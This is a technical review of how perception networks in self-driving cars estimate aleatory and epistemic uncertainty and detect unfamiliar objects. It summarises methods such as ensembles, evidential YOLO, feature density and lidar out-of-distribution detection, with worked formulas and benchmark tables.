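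Some detectors already have these groups, because one method of speeding up training uses several and then discards all but one. In a test with five groups on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, each group detected objects about equally well. Together, the groups performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Combined with dropout, they did better than a deep ensemble on several measures and required much less computation.

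However, all the groups share one encoder. If the encoder fails to separate a dark coat from a dark van, no group can recover the difference, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Separate networks could still disagree because each has its own encoder.

### Estimates from a single network

An evidential network outputs amounts of evidence, from which the software calculates both a probability and an uncertainty. Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-YOLO*, build such a version of YOLOv8, a widely used camera detector. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence for the class, $e$, and an amount against it, $\hat e$. With $\alpha = e + 1$ and $\beta = \hat e + 1$, the probability and the uncertainty are

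$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With no evidence, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 49 units of evidence on each side, the probability is still 0.5 but the uncertainty is 0.02. A single pass can therefore distinguish the Swahili word, where there is no evidence, from the coin, where there is plenty on both sides.

The same idea works for boxes because YOLOv8 divides the possible distance to each edge of a box into 16 intervals and outputs a probability for each. Ev-YOLO outputs an amount of evidence for each interval instead, and little total evidence means high uncertainty about that edge.

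The method runs about as fast as an ordinary network, but it relies on the strong assumption that a network trained on familiar images will give low evidence for unfamiliar ones. "Evidence" here is an output of the network, not a count of training examples. During training, a penalty reduces the evidence for wrong answers, but no training image shows how much evidence an unfamiliar object should get.

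Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues trained an ordinary YOLOv8 and their own evidential version on 6,481 images from KITTI, a driving dataset. They tested both on 1,000 other KITTI images, on nuScenes, which comes from other cities, and on MUSES, which contains bad weather. Using entropy as the measure of box uncertainty, they calculated how often a wrong detection had a higher uncertainty than a correct one, where 50% would be chance. The evidential version scored 94% on KITTI, 98% on nuScenes and 98% on MUSES. The ordinary version scored 79% on KITTI, 88% on nuScenes and 83% on MUSES.

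The quantity $u$, which should correspond most closely to epistemic uncertainty, did slightly worse than entropy in the same network, with 93% to 95%. The improvement therefore seems to come more from how the network was trained than from a separate measure of ignorance. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues leave separating the two kinds of uncertainty in box positions to future work. Both detectors also worked badly outside KITTI. On a standard accuracy score out of 100, the evidential version fell from 86 on KITTI to 17 on nuScenes and 7 on MUSES. Ranking the remaining boxes well does little to help a planner when the detector misses most of the road users.

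Feature-density methods use the network's internal description of an object, a list of numbers called features. Developers fit a probability density to the features of objects in the training data. On the road, features in a low-density region indicate an unfamiliar object. The method doesn't depend on disagreement between networks, so it could flag the horse-drawn carriage even when four networks agree on "car". It fails if the network gives the carriage the same features as a car. Developers can flag objects using the density alone, but converting it into a probability of error requires a further step.

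Another single-network method uses the gradient, which measures how much a prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that all weights are equally uncertain and use the gradient's squared length as the epistemic estimate. This takes one forward and one backward pass. On small artificial problems, the estimate's rank correlation with reference estimates that require much more computation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Their other tests used language models, so the method's value for driving is unknown.

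### Matching boxes and missing boxes

The formulas for classes and distances assume that all members describe the same object. In a detector, each member outputs its own list of boxes, in no particular order and often of different lengths, so the software must first match boxes across members. Yang and colleagues group boxes that overlap sufficiently and have the same class. This rule hides disagreement about the class. If half the members label an object "pedestrian" and half label it "cyclist", the software forms two groups that each contain only one class.

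A box's class and position also need separate uncertainty estimates. A detector can assign a probability near 1 to the class "person" for someone standing behind an open truck door, while its estimate of where the person's hidden side ends remains very uncertain. The planner therefore can't use a high class probability to determine how wide a gap to leave.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) use ensembles of separately trained PointPillars networks, which detect cars in lidar point clouds. They score uncertainty about a car's position and its existence separately. The position score is 1 minus the average overlap between the members' boxes, where identical boxes have an overlap of 1. The existence score is 1 minus the members' average confidence, and a member without a matching box counts as zero.

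Suppose three members of a four-member ensemble detect a car with a confidence of 0.8 and the fourth detects nothing. The existence score is 0.4, the same as if all four had detected the car with a confidence of 0.6. The score measures total uncertainty about existence, so it does not separate disagreement between members from low confidence shared by all of them. In the first case, the position score would be zero if the three boxes coincided, because the fourth member has no box to compare.

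Patel and Jung's software reports a detection only if at least three ensemble members contribute a box. If only two of four members find the car, the software outputs no box and therefore no uncertainty, even though the same split gave almost the highest possible epistemic uncertainty in the classification example. Accepting boxes from a single member would avoid this, but it would also keep every false detection that any one member makes. No rule for merging boxes can help if all four members miss the car.

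Patel and Jung also tested rejecting detections with high scores before they reach the planner. They chose thresholds in one condition to keep the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit, then applied those thresholds in another condition. When they treated each frame as independent, some thresholds failed to meet the limit after a change from near to far distance or from clear weather to rain. The thresholds that did meet it also rejected most of the correct detections, leaving real cars out of the planner's input. But neighbouring frames are not independent, and when Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, KITTI and nuScenes each had too few to determine whether any threshold met its limit.

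A network can also estimate uncertainty for each place on the ground instead of for each detected box. *UECP* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) divides the ground around a vehicle into 0.4-metre squares and trains part of the network to predict how few lidar points fall in each one. The system uses the resulting uncertainty map to decide how much weight to give data from other vehicles. Squares with few points get a high uncertainty whether or not the detector finds an object there, so the space behind the parked van would get a high value. But a delivery robot in full view would get a low value, even if the network has no class for it, because the lidar measures it well.

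### Query2Uncertainty on nuScenes and MultiCorrupt

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) combines learned variance with feature density and compares the result with ensembles and dropout. They built a DETR-style camera detector and a DETR-style lidar detector, and trained both on nuScenes, whose scenes come from Boston and Singapore. They used 40% of the validation data to calibrate the outputs and the rest to test them. To test the detectors in unfamiliar conditions, they used MultiCorrupt, which applies ten kinds of artificial corruption to the nuScenes data, such as snow, fog, darkness and missing lidar points, at three levels of severity.

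Their density method works on the object queries, each of which, after the decoder has processed it, is a list of 256 numbers describing one possible object. For each class, Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted a density to the queries that had correctly detected an object in the training data. On a new image, the software calculates how typical each query is and uses the result to adjust the detector's confidence and box variances. Untypical queries generally get lower confidence and larger variances.

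The class results use calibration error, the average gap between the detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. The standard calibration in the table fits a curve for each class that maps confidence to the share of correct detections. The density version replaces confidence with a weighted sum of confidence and density.

| Detector and test data | No calibration | Standard calibration | With density |
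|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, nuScenes | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Lidar, nuScenes | 15.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Camera, MultiCorrupt | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Lidar, MultiCorrupt | 22.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Camera, calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Ordinary calibration accounts for most of the improvement. Density adds very little on familiar data, as expected, and surprisingly little on damaged data. It helps class confidence most clearly when the data changes from Boston to Singapore, where the images are undamaged but the streets are different.

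Six-member ensembles and six runs of Monte Carlo dropout had slightly worse calibration errors than a single uncalibrated detector, between 9% and 10% for the camera and about 16% for the lidar. The ensemble also reduced the camera detector's accuracy score from 38 to 33. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the matching of boxes, which merged neighbouring objects in the rows of traffic cones and barriers common in nuScenes. Neither changing the matching rule nor doubling the number of members or runs solved the problem.

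The results for box position were even worse. The average gap between an interval's stated coverage and the share of true positions inside it was 29% for the camera ensemble and 23% for the lidar ensemble, compared with less than 5% for learned variance in a single network. Matching is probably not the only reason for the ensembles' larger gaps. The paper describes calculating the ensemble's variance from the spread of the members' boxes, which is only the epistemic term of the variance formula. Leaving out the average predicted variance would make the intervals too narrow, which is consistent with the paper's description of the ensembles as mainly overconfident. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against ensembles that include both terms.

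Density helped more with box positions than with classes when the data were damaged. For the lidar detector, standard calibration left an average gap of 5.3%, and density reduced it to 4.0%. In snow, the gap fell from 4.5% to 2.2%. But when the damage spatially misaligned the sensor data, density increased the gap from 7.6% to 8.9%, which was worse than no calibration, possibly because a displaced car's features stay typical while its position is wrong.

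The density calculation adds little running time. It took 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a data-centre graphics processor, and a simpler density model took 0.6 milliseconds and calibrated almost as well. The planner receives one confidence for each object and one variance for each dimension of its box. It cannot distinguish a large variance caused by few lidar points from one caused by an unfamiliar object unless the software also passes on the density.

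## Testing whether the estimates separate the two kinds

A network's aleatory and epistemic estimates for an object may both measure the same thing. If the separation is valid, the epistemic estimate falls as relevant training data grow, and the aleatory estimate follows the noise in the labels and sensors. Each estimate also changes little when the other's cause changes. Kendall and Gal's depth network came close to meeting these conditions, but their street-scene network did worse.

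An epistemic estimate that falls with more data may still be wrong. Young objects that this kind of test assumes that more data reduce the uncertainty, which is what it should check. As a fleet records more of its city, the members of an ensemble may agree more about everything, including a matt black barrier that the fleet never encounters. The estimate would then pass the test even though the developers knew no more about the barrier. Developers therefore need to vary which data they add as well as how much. Young also points out that a single epistemic number doesn't show whether to collect more data or different data.

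### A test plan for a driving dataset

The plan in the table is an example using half-hidden pedestrians. The developers keep the test recordings and the number of training steps the same throughout and repeat each training run from several random starting values.

| Change | Epistemic estimate should | Aleatory estimate should | Confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on 10%, 30% and 100% of the recordings with half-hidden pedestrians | Fall for half-hidden pedestrians | Stay level | Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so removing single frames removes little information |
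| Add recordings without half-hidden pedestrians | Barely change for them | Stay level | The new recordings may show something similar, such as half-hidden cyclists |
| Shift the labelled boxes at random in the training data | Rise only slightly | Rise by the variance of the shifts | Noisy labels make the correct answer harder to learn |
| Add noise to the camera images, in training and in testing | Rise only slightly | Rise | Noise in the test images alone would make them unfamiliar |
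| Leave one city out of training and test there | Rise | Change only if the city is noisier | The new city may also be darker or wetter |

Shifting the boxes gives the most exact check because the developers know how much noise they added. Suppose the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 metres for a pedestrian's position, and the developers randomly shift the training labels with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. Variances of independent errors add, so the predicted variance should rise from 0.09 to 0.25 square metres, giving a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

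The epistemic estimate should also rise a little, even if the separation is perfect. The average of 25 measurements has a variance of 0.0036 when each measurement has a variance of 0.09, and 0.01 when each has a variance of 0.25. A network does more than take an average, but it also needs more examples when the labels are noisier. Developers would need nearly three times as many examples with the shifted labels to keep the epistemic part level.

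For object classes, several people can label each object independently, and their disagreement can stand in for the true aleatory uncertainty. This works only if they see what the network sees. If the network sees a single frame but the annotators can play the whole video, they will recognise a pedestrian who is ambiguous in that frame, and their disagreement will be too low. Careless annotators make it too high. If every annotator draws the box around only the visible half of a person, they will all agree on the wrong box, and neither the network's aleatory estimate nor its epistemic one will reveal the error.

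Testing in a new city is a less direct check on epistemic estimates than it appears. Grünefeld and colleagues avoid using unfamiliar inputs for this purpose because Bayesian epistemic uncertainty depends on which models are still plausible, not on how far an input is from the training data. If all plausible models agree about an unfamiliar street in Singapore, a low estimate there is correct by that definition, even if the models are wrong.

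### Estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the largest test of separation in this literature, using ordinary photographs. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, they reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks, output a distribution over predictions. For these, they applied the entropy formula and compared how the aleatory and epistemic estimates ranked the images, using a rank correlation that is 1 when both estimates put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

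On ImageNet, the rank correlations between the aleatory and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods had a correlation of at least 0.93. A second family of formulas gave similar results, and the correlations barely fell when Mucsányi and colleagues artificially added epistemic uncertainty to the data. A developer who sorted images by either estimate would get much the same order.

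Part of the reason may be the way a classifier converts scores into probabilities. With two classes, the same change in score moves a probability near one half much further than one near 0 or 1. Suppose the scores of two ensemble members differ by the same amount for a dim figure and for a clear one. For the dim figure they output probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, which gives 0.96 bits of aleatory and 0.04 bits of epistemic uncertainty. For the clear figure they output 0.984 and 0.994, which gives 0.09 and 0.002 bits. Both estimates are much higher for the dim figure, although the difference in scores is the same.

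Some correlation between the aleatory and epistemic estimates is legitimate, because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, which gives a network less to learn from. Driving data probably have the same property, since distant pedestrians return few lidar points and annotators may also label fewer of these pedestrians. To find out how much correlation to expect, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the disagreement between human annotators with the networks' epistemic estimates from the second family of formulas. The rank correlation was at most 0.45. They conclude that the data cannot account for correlations above 0.78.

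The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because only the annotators' disagreement represents a true component. The other quantity is a network's estimate, and errors in that estimate would also lower the correlation, so two true components could have a correlation above 0.45.

Two unrelated methods give better evidence that separation is possible. An ordinary network's entropy followed the annotators' disagreement about as well as most other methods, with nearly all of them scoring between 0.37 and 0.46. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, did not follow the disagreement at all, but it was the best at detecting artificially damaged photographs. The rank correlation between the two methods' estimates was only 0.15.

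However, the Mahalanobis method had an unfair advantage because it was the only one trained to detect damage of exactly that severity. The advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. A similar feature-density method was the worst at the same task and scored a damaged photograph higher than an undamaged one only 67.5% of the time. In a car, the pair might therefore work only for the kinds of unfamiliarity that the developers anticipated when they tuned it.

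These results count against the formulas, not the distinction itself. The benchmark depends on the distinction, because it uses the annotators' disagreement as the true aleatory uncertainty and then shows that the formulas do not isolate it. Mucsányi and colleagues also note that their networks had finished training on a large dataset, which leaves less epistemic uncertainty than in a network trained on few examples.

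Neither CIFAR-10 nor ImageNet contains driving scenes, and in both the model predicts one class per image instead of a list of boxes with positions. The methods also ranked differently on the two datasets, and on nine of the thirteen tasks the correlation between the rankings was 0.5 or less. Developers can expect high correlations between the aleatory and epistemic estimates in their own detectors too, but they can't use these rankings to choose a method for a car.

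### Bias that looks like noise

Even if the two estimates were uncorrelated, they could still leave something out. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, start from the standard decomposition of the expected squared error. If $f$ is the true average outcome for an input, $\hat f$ is the prediction of one trained network, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction over all the networks that the same method could have produced, then

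$$E\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (f-\bar f)^2 + E\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big].$$

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is aleatory. The squared bias and the variance between networks are epistemic, because a better model or more data could reduce them. Of these two epistemic terms, an ensemble estimates only the variance between networks, because estimating the bias would require comparing the predictions with the truth.

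Bias inflates the aleatory estimate, because a network learns its variance from its own errors and has no way to separate systematic error from noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true noise in a pedestrian's measured distance has a variance of 0.09. The members of an ensemble place half-hidden pedestrians 0.4 metres too far away on average, which gives a squared bias of 0.16, and the variance between members is 0.01. Each member learns from squared errors that average 0.26, so the software reports an aleatory variance of 0.26 and an epistemic variance of 0.01. The correct values are 0.09 and 0.17. The developers would conclude that more data could hardly help, although about two thirds of the squared error is reducible.

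Jiménez and colleagues show this with an artificial curve. The left side oscillates quickly and is hard to learn, but its data contain almost no noise. The right side is smooth and easy to learn, but its data are noisy. If the estimates separated the two kinds well, epistemic uncertainty would be high on the left and aleatory uncertainty would be high on the right. They trained a deep ensemble, which failed to follow the oscillations. On the left, its aleatory estimate was far above the true noise and its epistemic estimate stayed low.

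Jiménez and colleagues divide the bias into two sources. Approximation error arises when no setting of the weights could represent the truth, as with the straight line through the stopping distances. Estimation bias arises because the data are finite and because training includes penalties that keep the network's function simple, which pull predictions away from the truth even when some setting of the weights would be right. The researchers consider estimation bias more important for large networks, because these can represent almost anything.

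Common methods also miss part of the variance. If the fleet had driven on other days, it would have recorded other pedestrians, and training would have produced a different network. Jiménez and colleagues call this variation "data uncertainty", and they call the variation from random starting values and the order of the training images "procedural uncertainty". When all members of an ensemble learn from the same recordings, their disagreement reflects only procedural uncertainty. Training each member on a different random selection of recordings would capture some of the data uncertainty, but each member would then have fewer distinct recordings to learn from.

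A fifth source, distributional uncertainty, arises when the road differs from the training data.

The experiment used artificial data, with a real but non-driving dataset in an appendix. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Wizgall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. They took real measurements, such as the noise of aircraft wing sections, and generated new target values from a known random process so that they could calculate the true uncertainties. The estimates from existing methods followed the variance between models but responded only weakly to bias.

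This is again a criticism of the estimators. Jiménez and colleagues need a clear concept of aleatory uncertainty to show that the estimates overstate it. Their word "fundamentally" is justified for a network working alone on the road, which has no access to the truth. Developers with labelled test recordings, however, can calculate the average error for half-hidden pedestrians and would find the 0.4 metres, though they can do this only for conditions they thought to test.

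### Several quantities under two names

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, criticise the concept as machine-learning researchers use it. They find that researchers have used "aleatoric" for at least four quantities, which can all differ. In an invented example, a network predicts whether a person at the kerb will step out. In the training city 10% of people do, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. In the city where the developers test the network 30% do, which gives 0.88 bits. The ensemble members' predictions might have an average entropy of 0.6 bits. The fourth quantity is the entropy that would remain in the network's predictions after training on unlimited data, which depends on where the data came from. A test that compares an estimate with one of these quantities gives little information about the other three.

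"Epistemic" is also ambiguous. It can mean the entropy that unlimited data would remove from a prediction, the uncertainty about the network's weights, or the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. Uncertainty about the weights can be large but harmless, because many different weight settings give exactly the same predictions.

Most software calculates mutual information, which Bickford Smith and colleagues regard as only an estimate of the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove. The estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose that all the ensemble members assign a 0.5 probability of "pedestrian" to a new type of figure because nothing in training prepared them for it. The mutual information is zero, but if 90% of such figures are pedestrians, enough data would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47. Now suppose that half the members assign 0.99 and half assign 0.01,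 so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. If half of such figures are pedestrians, unlimited data would bring every member to 0.5 and the entropy would remain at 1 bit.

Mutual information would be right on average if the spread of the ensemble members matched a correct posterior distribution over a correct set of models. A handful of networks trained from different starting values may not meet this condition. Bickford Smith and colleagues still recommend mutual information for some purposes, such as choosing which scenes to label next, because it roughly measures how much one more label would reduce uncertainty about the weights. They would derive the measure of uncertainty from the decision being made and the consequences of getting it wrong.

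Researchers disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is even in a case with no estimation error. *Position*, the 2025 paper on language-model agents by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, describes a learner that has ruled out all but two models, one giving an outcome a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of plausible models, it is close to its minimum. If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen.

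This objection is to the concept itself, or at least to the hope of a single definition. It matters less for a car than for the chatbots that Kirchhof and colleagues mainly have in mind, whose users can make any question clearer or vaguer as the conversation goes on. A detector has fixed inputs and a fixed list of classes, and its developers can write down which definition they use. But a car that slows down for a second look is closer to a chatbot asking a follow-up question, because slowing down changes which uncertainties the car can reduce.

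Other critics accept the two kinds but think more are needed. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, add uncertainty about the domain. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds uncertainty about whether the variables and categories are adequate. The delivery robot would be an example of this last kind.

### The case for keeping the distinction

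Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier (2026) defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Alamri and colleagues, the paper attributes the problems to the limits of current mathematical frameworks and accepts that the line between the two kinds depends on the model. Waegeman, who wrote the comparison of the coin and the Swahili word with Hüllermeier, is now one of the critics of the estimators. Their positions are compatible, since someone can consider the distinction indispensable and still find every current estimate of it incomplete.

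If the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, different measures of them need not contradict each other. Alamri and colleagues try to show this by deriving all the measures from one quantity, subjective risk. They calculate it by drawing outcomes from the model's own predictions and measuring how badly the true probability would have predicted them, whereas the usual method compares predictions with outcomes from the world. Predictions of things that never happen therefore have a high subjective risk.

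With squared error and an event that either happens or does not, the average subjective risk of an ensemble is

$$(\bar p-p^*)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(1-p_m),$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability. The last two terms are the epistemic and aleatory parts of the variance split for classes. If the loss is logarithmic instead of squared, the same steps give the entropy split. In this view, mutual information reacts more strongly to gaps near 0 and 1 because the logarithmic loss does, so the behaviour that Wimmer and colleagues criticised follows from the choice of loss.

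The two networks gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 that the figure beside the van was a pedestrian. If 90% of such figures are really pedestrians, the bias term is 0.25, the epistemic term is 0.04 and the aleatory term is 0.20. The software can calculate the epistemic and aleatory terms without knowing the truth, but not the bias term. For the horse-drawn carriage that four networks call a car with a probability of 0.99, the epistemic term is zero and the aleatory term is 0.01, so nearly all of the risk is in the bias term of 0.98, which the software cannot calculate.

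Jiménez and colleagues would count the bias as epistemic uncertainty that the estimate misses. Alamri and colleagues treat it as a comparison between the model and reality, not as uncertainty. On their account, an ensemble's estimate doesn't fail by ignoring bias, because it was never supposed to include it. This definition clarifies what the estimate means but doesn't reduce the danger of approaching the carriage. A safety case must cover the bias under either definition, using evidence from labelled tests.

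Alamri and colleagues use ensembles to show how far the labels depend on the model. If a developer trains five networks and will install one at random, the disagreement between the five is epistemic, because it reflects uncertainty about which network the car will have. If the car always averages all five, that uncertainty disappears, and the same disagreement becomes part of the entropy of a single combined prediction, which researchers usually call aleatory. The total uncertainty is the same in both cases. The algebra is correct, but a developer should be wary of treating the disagreement as aleatory. If the five networks disagree about half-hidden figures at dusk, training on more images of such figures would probably reduce the disagreement, whether the car uses one network or all five.

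## Detecting objects and scenes outside the training data

Out-of-distribution detection checks, while the car drives, for inputs that are unlike the training data. An input can be unfamiliar because it contains a new kind of object, such as a delivery robot, or because it shows familiar objects in new conditions, such as cars in heavy snow. The two cases need different remedies, because a good network should still recognise a car in snow but has no correct label for the robot.

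Unfamiliar inputs differ from uncertain ones, since a network's prediction can be uncertain for a familiar kind of figure at dusk and confident for a kind of object it wasn't trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary photographs that fit several labels with photographs of classes absent from training. Scores based on the network's uncertainty ranked the unfamiliar photograph higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

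### Scores from the perception network

An ensemble's epistemic score can reveal objects with too few training examples, but it misses any object on which all the members make the same confident error. Li and colleagues argue that the score also becomes less useful as the training data grow, because the members agree more even about unfamiliar objects. In a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the familiar classes, adding training images made an epistemic score worse at detecting other objects, until it performed about as well as the score of a single ordinary network.

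Distance and density scores can flag an unfamiliar object even when the network classifies it with high confidence, but not if the features the network extracts match those of a familiar object. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A distance score ranked dog images as less familiar than images from the training classes only 54% of the time.

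A more accurate density model is not always better at detecting unfamiliar objects. Suppose a feature averages 0 for familiar objects and 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An accurate density for the familiar objects is equally low at 2 and −2, so objects at these values get the same score, although one at −2 is almost certainly familiar. Li and colleagues point out that a badly wrong model, centred far below zero, would separate the two groups better.

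Developers can also use sample outliers in training, either by training the network to make uncertain predictions about them or by adding an "unknown" class. This works for objects that resemble the samples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unknown" class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "unknown" but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another test, training with outliers lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. Using this method in a car could therefore make it somewhat better at flagging delivery robots but somewhat worse at recognising cars in snow.

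### Checks from geometry, other sensors and time

A car can look for obstacles without classifying them. One method removes the lidar points that lie on the ground and groups the rest into clusters, each of which may be an obstacle. A delivery robot and a horse-drawn carriage would both produce clusters, however the network classified them. However, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, warn that ground removal is sensitive to its settings and loses many of the smaller objects. The method also cannot detect hazards with no height, such as oil or black ice.

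*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to camera images. A network outlines the road, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, checks each gap in the outline as a possible obstacle. The method depends on the network leaving a gap where the obstacle is. In an example from *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019), however, a network labelled two storage crates almost entirely as road. According to *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024), networks sometimes give an unfamiliar object the class of its surroundings even when the two look nothing alike.

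Disagreement between sensors can also reveal objects that one network cannot recognise, as well as faults in a single sensor. If the lidar measures a solid surface where the camera network finds clear road, at least one of them is wrong, and the software can raise an alarm without having a class for the object. It can also raise false alarms, for example when the lidar picks up steam from a drain. The software has to compare the sensors before it merges their data into one list of objects, because the disagreement may no longer be visible afterwards.

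Cross-checks between sensors cannot catch an object that every sensor misses. Fraunhofer IKS's *Searching for the unknown* notes that a system cannot react to something it cannot sense. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 1% of unfamiliar objects. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss 1 in 10,000 of these objects. If a fifth of the camera's misses have a cause, such as dense fog, that also makes the lidar miss the object, both miss at least 1 in 500.

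Implausible change over time is another warning sign. A real object does not turn from a pedestrian into a post and back within half a second, so rapid changes suggest that the network has no stable interpretation of it. *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) attributes a fatal collision in 2018 partly to software that did not respond to fluctuating perception results. A check for such changes would miss a carriage that the network labels as a car in every frame, or an object that it never detects. It must also allow for normal sudden changes, such as a person stepping out from behind a van.

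### The SemanticKITTI experiment

Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, tested whether an epistemic score detects unfamiliar objects better than total uncertainty does. They used SemanticKITTI, a set of lidar scans in which annotators labelled each point with a class. They trained a network on 19 classes and left out an outlier class containing rubbish bins, placards, animals and other objects that fit none of the 19. They measured how well different scores separated the outliers from everything else.

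Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner's software turns each scan into an image of 64 by 1,024 pixels, and a network calculates 32 features for every pixel. A Gaussian mixture model describes the features of each class with two bell-shaped distributions. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner treat the means and variances as uncertain and estimate a posterior distribution for them from the training data. For a new scan, the software draws 20 sets of means and variances from this posterior and uses each set to assign every pixel to the class with the highest density. A pixel's epistemic score is the entropy of its 20 classifications, which is zero when they all agree.

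| Method | Score | AUROC | Average precision | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Total entropy | 73.03% | 16.14% | 76.48% |
| Mixture model alone | Entropy of one prediction | 87.62% | 26.14% | 48.84% |
| Mixture model with uncertain parameters | Entropy of 20 answers | 91.06% | 37.67% | 40.14% |

AUROC is the chance that a random outlier pixel scores higher than a random familiar one. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are outliers, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. The last column gives the share of familiar pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the outlier pixels.

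Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner blame the ensemble's poor results on aleatory uncertainty. In one scan, the ensemble had high total entropy along the border between pavement and vegetation, where a pixel could reasonably belong to either, and missed a placard completely.

Most of the improvement in AUROC comes from the mixture model alone, whose score is ordinary entropy and does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The mixture model accounts for about four fifths of that improvement and three quarters of the reduction in false positives, and the epistemic layer adds the rest. For average precision, the epistemic layer accounts for slightly over half of the improvement.

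A more direct test would have compared the ensemble's total entropy with its mutual information, to show how much separating epistemic from aleatory uncertainty helps within one method. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner left this out because they consider mutual information undefined for inputs outside the training distribution. That may be true of the ideal quantity, but software can calculate the usual estimate for any input.

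Their own score probably doesn't fully exclude aleatory uncertainty either. If a pixel lies close to the boundary between two classes, tiny changes in the means can switch its class, so the 20 answers split even when the model's parameters are well known. This may be one reason the method still raised false alarms at fences, poles and other thin structures.

### Why most flagged pixels are false alarms

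At a false-positive rate of 40%, most of the pixels the detector flags are familiar, because familiar pixels greatly outnumber unfamiliar ones. If 1% of pixels are unfamiliar, an image of 10,000 pixels contains 100 unfamiliar ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 40% of the 9,900 familiar pixels, which is 3,960. Only 95 of the 4,055 flagged pixels, or 2.3%, are therefore unfamiliar. At the ensemble's false-positive rate of 76%, the share falls to 1.2%.

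In general, if a share $\pi$ of pixels is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the familiar ones, the share of flagged pixels that are unfamiliar is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall from 40% to just under 1% for half of the flagged pixels to be correct.

The assumed 1% is high. For the STU dataset, Nekrasov and colleagues drove a car with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar past objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. They recorded 70 sequences, two with objects they came across in traffic and 68 with objects they had placed on quiet roads. A scan typically has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to an unfamiliar object. Networks often assigned these objects to a familiar class with high confidence, and one labelled a chair as a vehicle.

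### Recent results on unfamiliar road objects

The table compares four methods on the 19 validation sequences of STU.

| Method | Basis of the score | Average precision | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Total or maximum uncertainty across three networks | 6.9% | 37.3% |
| LIDO | Distance in feature space | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| REL | Training with artificial outliers | 10.7% | 11.6% |
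| ReinSeg | Feature distance, with camera images added | 35.7% | 10.6% |

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) introduces a method called LIDO. During training, LIDO pulls the features of each class towards a typical example of that class and away from zero. On the road, it treats a point as suspicious if its features are far from every typical example or close to zero. LIDO takes 38 milliseconds per scan, compared with 287 for an ensemble of three networks running in parallel. However, its average precision was lower on STU's 51 test sequences (15%) than in validation, so the validation result may overstate how well it detects unfamiliar objects.

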